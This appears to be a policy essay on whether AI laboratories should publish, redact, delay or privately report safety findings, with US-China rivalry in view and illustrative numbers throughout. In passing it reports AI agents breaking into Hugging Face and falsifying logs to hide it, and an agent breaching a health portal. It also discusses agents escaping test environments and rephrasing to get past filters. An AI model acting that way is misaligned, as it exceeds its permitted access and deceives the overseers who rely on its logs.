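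He used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race between developers. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo would have companies publish their best internal test scores and a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe their systems are not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission, and at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He doesn't want laboratories to publish everything, and he would still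 keep model weights away from terrorists. He admits that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in any particular set of policies.

He gives two reasons for thinking this cost is smaller than people claim. One is that China will already know most of the information through spying and hacking, even if it doesn't have the weights or the code. The other is that much of it, such as the reasoning in a safety case, wouldn't help China go faster.

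The second reason is stronger because it holds even if the spies fail. The first is plausible in general but much less certain for a particular finding. Kokotajlo has said elsewhere that security experts at major laboratories tell him China has probably already penetrated their companies and could take whatever it really wanted. That is a second-hand report of anonymous opinions, and even if the experts are right, China has not necessarily taken a given finding.

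### What publication gives a rival that theft doesn't

Publication gives a finding to every rival at once, free and usually in full. A state that steals the finding may get only an early draft or half of a conversation, and it may spend millions of dollars on the operation.

A stolen finding may also never reach the people who could use it. An intelligence service that obtains a training method may be slow to pass it to Chinese companies, because if they all adopted it at once, the laboratory might realise it had a spy. Prosecutors found no evidence that anyone in China built anything from Linwei Ding's files. A 50% chance of theft is therefore a smaller loss than a 50% chance of publication.

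Supporters of withholding can add that even a temporary secret may be worth keeping. This is clearest for a security flaw. If engineers need two weeks to repair it, the laboratory only has to keep it secret for that long.

They can also argue from Kokotajlo's own premise that if spies can easily get into the laboratories, the obvious response is to improve security rather than give the findings away. That is fair, but the highest level of security would take years to reach, and many findings from 2026 will be obsolete by then, while outsiders lose access to a finding as soon as a laboratory withholds it. Better security also usually means that fewer people inside the company see each finding, which worsens the problem Kokotajlo raises of relying on a few dozen overworked checkers.

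American companies also compete with each other. In the forum comments under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader pointed out that these companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so Kokotajlo's measures would tell them things they didn't know. They would learn which research directions were promising, find it easier to attract investors and have more answers to distil. Another reader replied that this matters for safety only if a company with a bigger lead would use more of that lead for safety. Neither offered evidence on that question, and it is hard to see how anyone could get much before a company is in that position.

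### Who goes without the finding

Outside researchers can't test a model that a company uses only internally. If the company has found that the model deceives its testers, outsiders can't check the result, look for the cause or try to fix the problem. They may still discover the same problem in other models, but usually later and with less computing power.

If a laboratory keeps a safety finding secret, other laboratories may repeat a mistake it already understands. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Any company that supervises its agents by reading their logs would want to know that. Regulators also need such findings, because they can't decide whether a company's precautions are adequate unless the company tells them what went wrong. Some of these regulators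 are outside the United States. Australia, for example, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

Shutting out a rival state's researchers sometimes means shutting out one's own colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI research more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, researchers in China have also been the most frequent foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though Americans write most of those papers without foreign co-authors. If a finding is kept secret from Chinese scientists, their American co-authors can't work on it with them.

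The company that decides what to withhold also has its own interests. A report that its model failed a test may embarrass it, worry its customers or lead to an investigation, whether or not the report would help China. Outsiders who know only that the company cited national security can't tell whether that was its main reason.

### An illustrative calculation

A short calculation shows how two people can agree about the harms and still disagree about secrecy. All the numbers in it are invented. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival would not otherwise get a usable version of the finding in time. Let $H$ be the harm if the rival has the finding, and $B$ the benefit to everyone if the finding makes the rival's systems safer. Finally, let $L$ be the loss to outside researchers, other laboratories and regulators. The value of withholding is

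$$V = q(H - B) - L.$$

If $V$ is positive, the laboratory should withhold the finding. The harm and the benefit are multiplied by $q$ because withholding keeps the finding from the rival only with that probability. The loss $L$ is not multiplied by $q$ because universities and regulators still don't get the finding when the rival steals it.

To estimate $q$, multiply the chances that the rival fails to steal the finding, fails to learn it from the laboratory's products and fails to discover it independently. Suppose that $H$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $L$ is 20, in whatever unit one likes:

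| | Secure laboratory, slow rival | Leaky laboratory, fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of learning it from products | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of independent discovery | 30% | 70% |
| $q$ | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50% | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 11% |
| $q(H - B)$ | 40 | 9 |
| $L$ | 20 | 20 |
| Value of withholding, $V$ | **+20** | **−11** |

The laboratory should withhold the finding in the first case and publish it in the second, although the finding is equally dangerous in both. With these values of $H$, $B$ and $L$, the answer changes when $q$ falls below 25%.

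With the same numbers, better security has limited benefit. If the leaky laboratory cut its chance of theft from 60% to 20%, $q$ would rise to only about 22%, and publication would still be slightly better. Even if it eliminated theft, $q$ would be 27% and withholding would be barely worthwhile, because a fast rival would probably discover the finding on its own. Spending on security helps most with findings that rivals are unlikely to make themselves.

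Two further results don't depend on $q$. If the benefit of a safer rival is greater than the harm, withholding is a mistake even if secrecy works perfectly. If the rival has no use for the finding, the laboratory gains nothing from secrecy and outsiders still lose. RAND's argument about seatbelts and brakes is in effect a claim that $H$ can exceed $B$ even for a finding that improves only safety.

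The calculation is cruder than any real decision. It treats the three ways of getting a finding as independent, but a rival already working on a problem knows better what to steal and can fill the gaps in a partial copy. It also puts a lost research opportunity and a military disadvantage on one scale, which nobody has a good method for doing. It is still useful for showing which estimates matter. The dispute over whether China has spies in the laboratories, for example, concerns only one part of $q$, and for some findings that part hardly affects the answer.

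### How risky it is to share safety research

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of safety research in which rival states might cooperate. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, including safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure consists of shared computers and software for research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

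They consider four risks in each area. Joint work might speed up AI development everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other sensitive information, or give a dishonest partner an opportunity to do harm. They rate the risks as follows:

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
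| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is also fairly safe, since the two sides can limit it to claims agreed in advance. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. However, a partner might hide a back door in a jointly built verification system in order to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing that danger by developing the system in public and paying people to find its flaws.

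None of the ratings is higher than moderate, which suggests that a good deal of safety research could reach a rival without much danger. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they concern cooperation rather than publication. Publication removes most of the risk in the last column, because readers of a paper get no access to the laboratory's computers. But it also gives the laboratory less control over who learns what, since anyone can read a published paper, while partners in a joint project can choose what to tell each other.

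The four areas also leave out training methods such as RLHF, the kind of safety finding most likely to make a rival's models better.

### Test results

A test result usually has two parts with very different risks. The score shows that a model failed, or how often. The test materials show how the researchers made it fail and may include questions written by weapons experts.

Bucknall and colleagues explain why the materials can be sensitive. Testers try to get the best possible performance from a model to learn how dangerous it could be in skilled hands, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to develop that ability measure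 their progress. Tests of whether a model makes false or biased statements carry much less of this risk.

A laboratory can often publish a model's score on a test for a dangerous ability without publishing the test questions. A rival that learns the model has this ability might then look for it in its own model. That could be harmful if the rival wanted a weapon, but it could also help the rival add a safeguard. This risk hardly applies to most failures, such as a model cheating in programming tests or flattering its users.

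### Incident analyses

Whether an incident analysis is worth withholding can change as soon as the company repairs the fault. Suppose a laboratory discovers how an agent got out of its test environment and needs a month to close the gap. If it published a full account before then, attackers could use it immediately, while outsiders lose little by waiting the month. With invented numbers in the formula again, if $q$ is 80%, $H$ is 100, $B$ is zero and $L$ is 2, withholding is worth +78.

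After the repair, the harm might fall to 5, while the loss from permanent secrecy would grow to perhaps 20. Withholding the analysis would then be worth at most −15, even if no rival could ever get it by other means, so one of the best candidates for secrecy would have become one of the worst.

Some faults last much longer. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can repair it for all users at once, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Other companies may have the same weakness in their models and repair it more slowly. In such cases the company could publish the general lesson, for instance that agents may falsify their logs, and withhold the details an attacker would need.

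### Training methods

The case for withholding is strongest for training methods, because a rival can use them on its own models, but they are also among the hardest findings to keep secret. A laboratory that withholds one may give up the benefits of publication for a short and uncertain advantage.

The answer depends on the technique. One that makes a model much better at following complicated instructions would help any company or army, so $H$ could be large, but one that only makes a model less likely to resist being switched off would improve few products. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that a state might share a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, if sharing it reduced global risk and revealed no sensitive information. The country that developed the technique would benefit if Chinese laboratories used it,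 since an AI system that copied itself out of one might spread beyond China.

Many methods fall in between, and their developers may not know at first how much a method improves performance. OpenAI's researchers could hardly have measured how useful RLHF would be to China's armed forces.

### Safeguard designs

Cryptography offers a precedent for publishing the design of a safeguard. The United States chose its Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition in which specialists from many countries tried to break the candidates. Bucknall and colleagues also point to international cryptographic standards, which countries developed together while each kept its own secure implementation.

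The precedent applies only partly to AI. A good cipher remains secure when an attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Many AI safeguards have nothing like a key. If a program blocks dangerous requests by looking for certain patterns, someone who knows the patterns can rephrase the request to avoid them. The general design is usually much safer to publish than the exact rules, and it is what other companies need most.

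Laboratories could also share ways of testing safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperating on tests of monitoring and control systems would not seem to carry the same risks as cooperating on tests of the models themselves. A test showing that a monitor missed one attack in ten would help every company that used a similar monitor, but the attacks it missed would still work until someone improved the monitor.

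### Publishing with redactions

Many findings contain both a useful lesson and a dangerous detail, so a laboratory can publish the lesson and redact the detail. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, takes this approach. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release new models. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws.

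The law also limits this freedom by requiring a developer to describe the kind of material it has removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which makes it riskier to hide an embarrassing result behind a false claim of danger, because an investigator might later ask for the original.

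But the company makes the first decision about what to remove, and "trade secrets" is broad enough to cover a training method that has nothing to do with national security. Redaction also prevents readers from checking a claim, as happened with the Gladstone AI report on OpenAI's alleged weaknesses. It can even help an attacker. If a company writes that it has removed the description of a flaw in its monitoring software, a spy knows which team's files to look for.

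### Publishing after a delay

Delaying publication works well when the danger has a natural end, such as the repair of a flaw. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair them before publishing the details. The delay protects users during the repair, and the deadline puts pressure on the maker to finish it. An AI laboratory could treat a flaw in its own controls the same way.

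A laboratory that withholds a training method has no repair to wait for, so it would have to guess how long its advantage will last. It could instead promise to publish when a competitor publishes something equivalent or when a fixed period ends, whichever comes first. Once a rival has released a similar method, further secrecy mainly hurts people who might have learned from comparing the two.

The deadline has to be firm, because a company that can extend a delay may keep finding reasons to do so, especially if the result is unflattering or the team that produced it has moved on. Even a short delay does some harm when models change quickly. A warning that arrives six months late may describe a model that millions of people have already used and that its developer has since replaced.

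### Telling only the government

A laboratory can also send its most sensitive findings to a government body instead of publishing them. For example, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them, and exempts the reports from public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

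This keeps regulators informed while denying the details to rivals who don't have spies. But every new recipient is another place to steal from. If each holder of a finding had an independent 5% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of five holders would lose it is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

A well-guarded government network might be much safer than the laboratory's own systems, but putting a copy there would still add some risk, because the laboratory keeps its own. An institute that receives reports from several companies would also be an especially attractive target, since a single spy there could read about all of them. Even a trusted partner can bring in a spy, as the British delegation did when it brought Klaus Fuchs to Los Alamos.

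Outside researchers and other laboratories would gain only if the government passed something on. An institute could warn every developer about a common fault without naming the company that found it, or publish a conclusion without the test questions. If it did neither, only a small group of company leaders and officials would read the findings, which is very close to what Kokotajlo fears.

His own proposal, also a compromise, is that a company let thousands of outside researchers study its models and make their own findings, instead of publishing every finding itself. One commenter objected that companies had been unwilling to give academics even models with the safeguards removed, because it is hard to tell harmful use from legitimate testing. The commenter later accepted that monitoring could work if each researcher sent few requests and people using AI checked about 0.1% of the conversations.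 Some researchers might still pass what they learned to a rival, since 10,000 people are hard to vet.

### Whether the United States and China have exchanged findings

The American and Chinese governments have begun official talks on AI, but there is no public sign that they have exchanged any safety findings. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says they held their first dialogue in the United States in September 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. They discussed the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about major incidents.

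The agreement left the most important details open. A few days later, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A notice that an agent has attacked a hospital would help the other government respond, but it would be a safety finding only if it also explained how the agent escaped its controls.

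Paul Triolo, the specialist in China's technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought the channel could be useful in a crisis, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect technical cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

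Chinese participants seem to want somewhat more. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible subjects for the next round, including a common definition of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, the information each side should share and the consequences of failing to report. It argued that without records of past incidents nobody could learn how the risks were changing. This supports sharing analyses as well as alerts, though the commentary does not commit the Chinese government to doing so.

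Bessent came closest to describing an exchange of findings. On 10 November he said that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, these practices could range from a low-risk protocol to a fairly sensitive test method. Bessent was also describing only an expected exchange, and he did not mention sharing results.

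The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month produced a different kind of agreement. Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement does not require either side to reveal how its systems fail.

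The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could compare these requirements without sharing unpublished test results.
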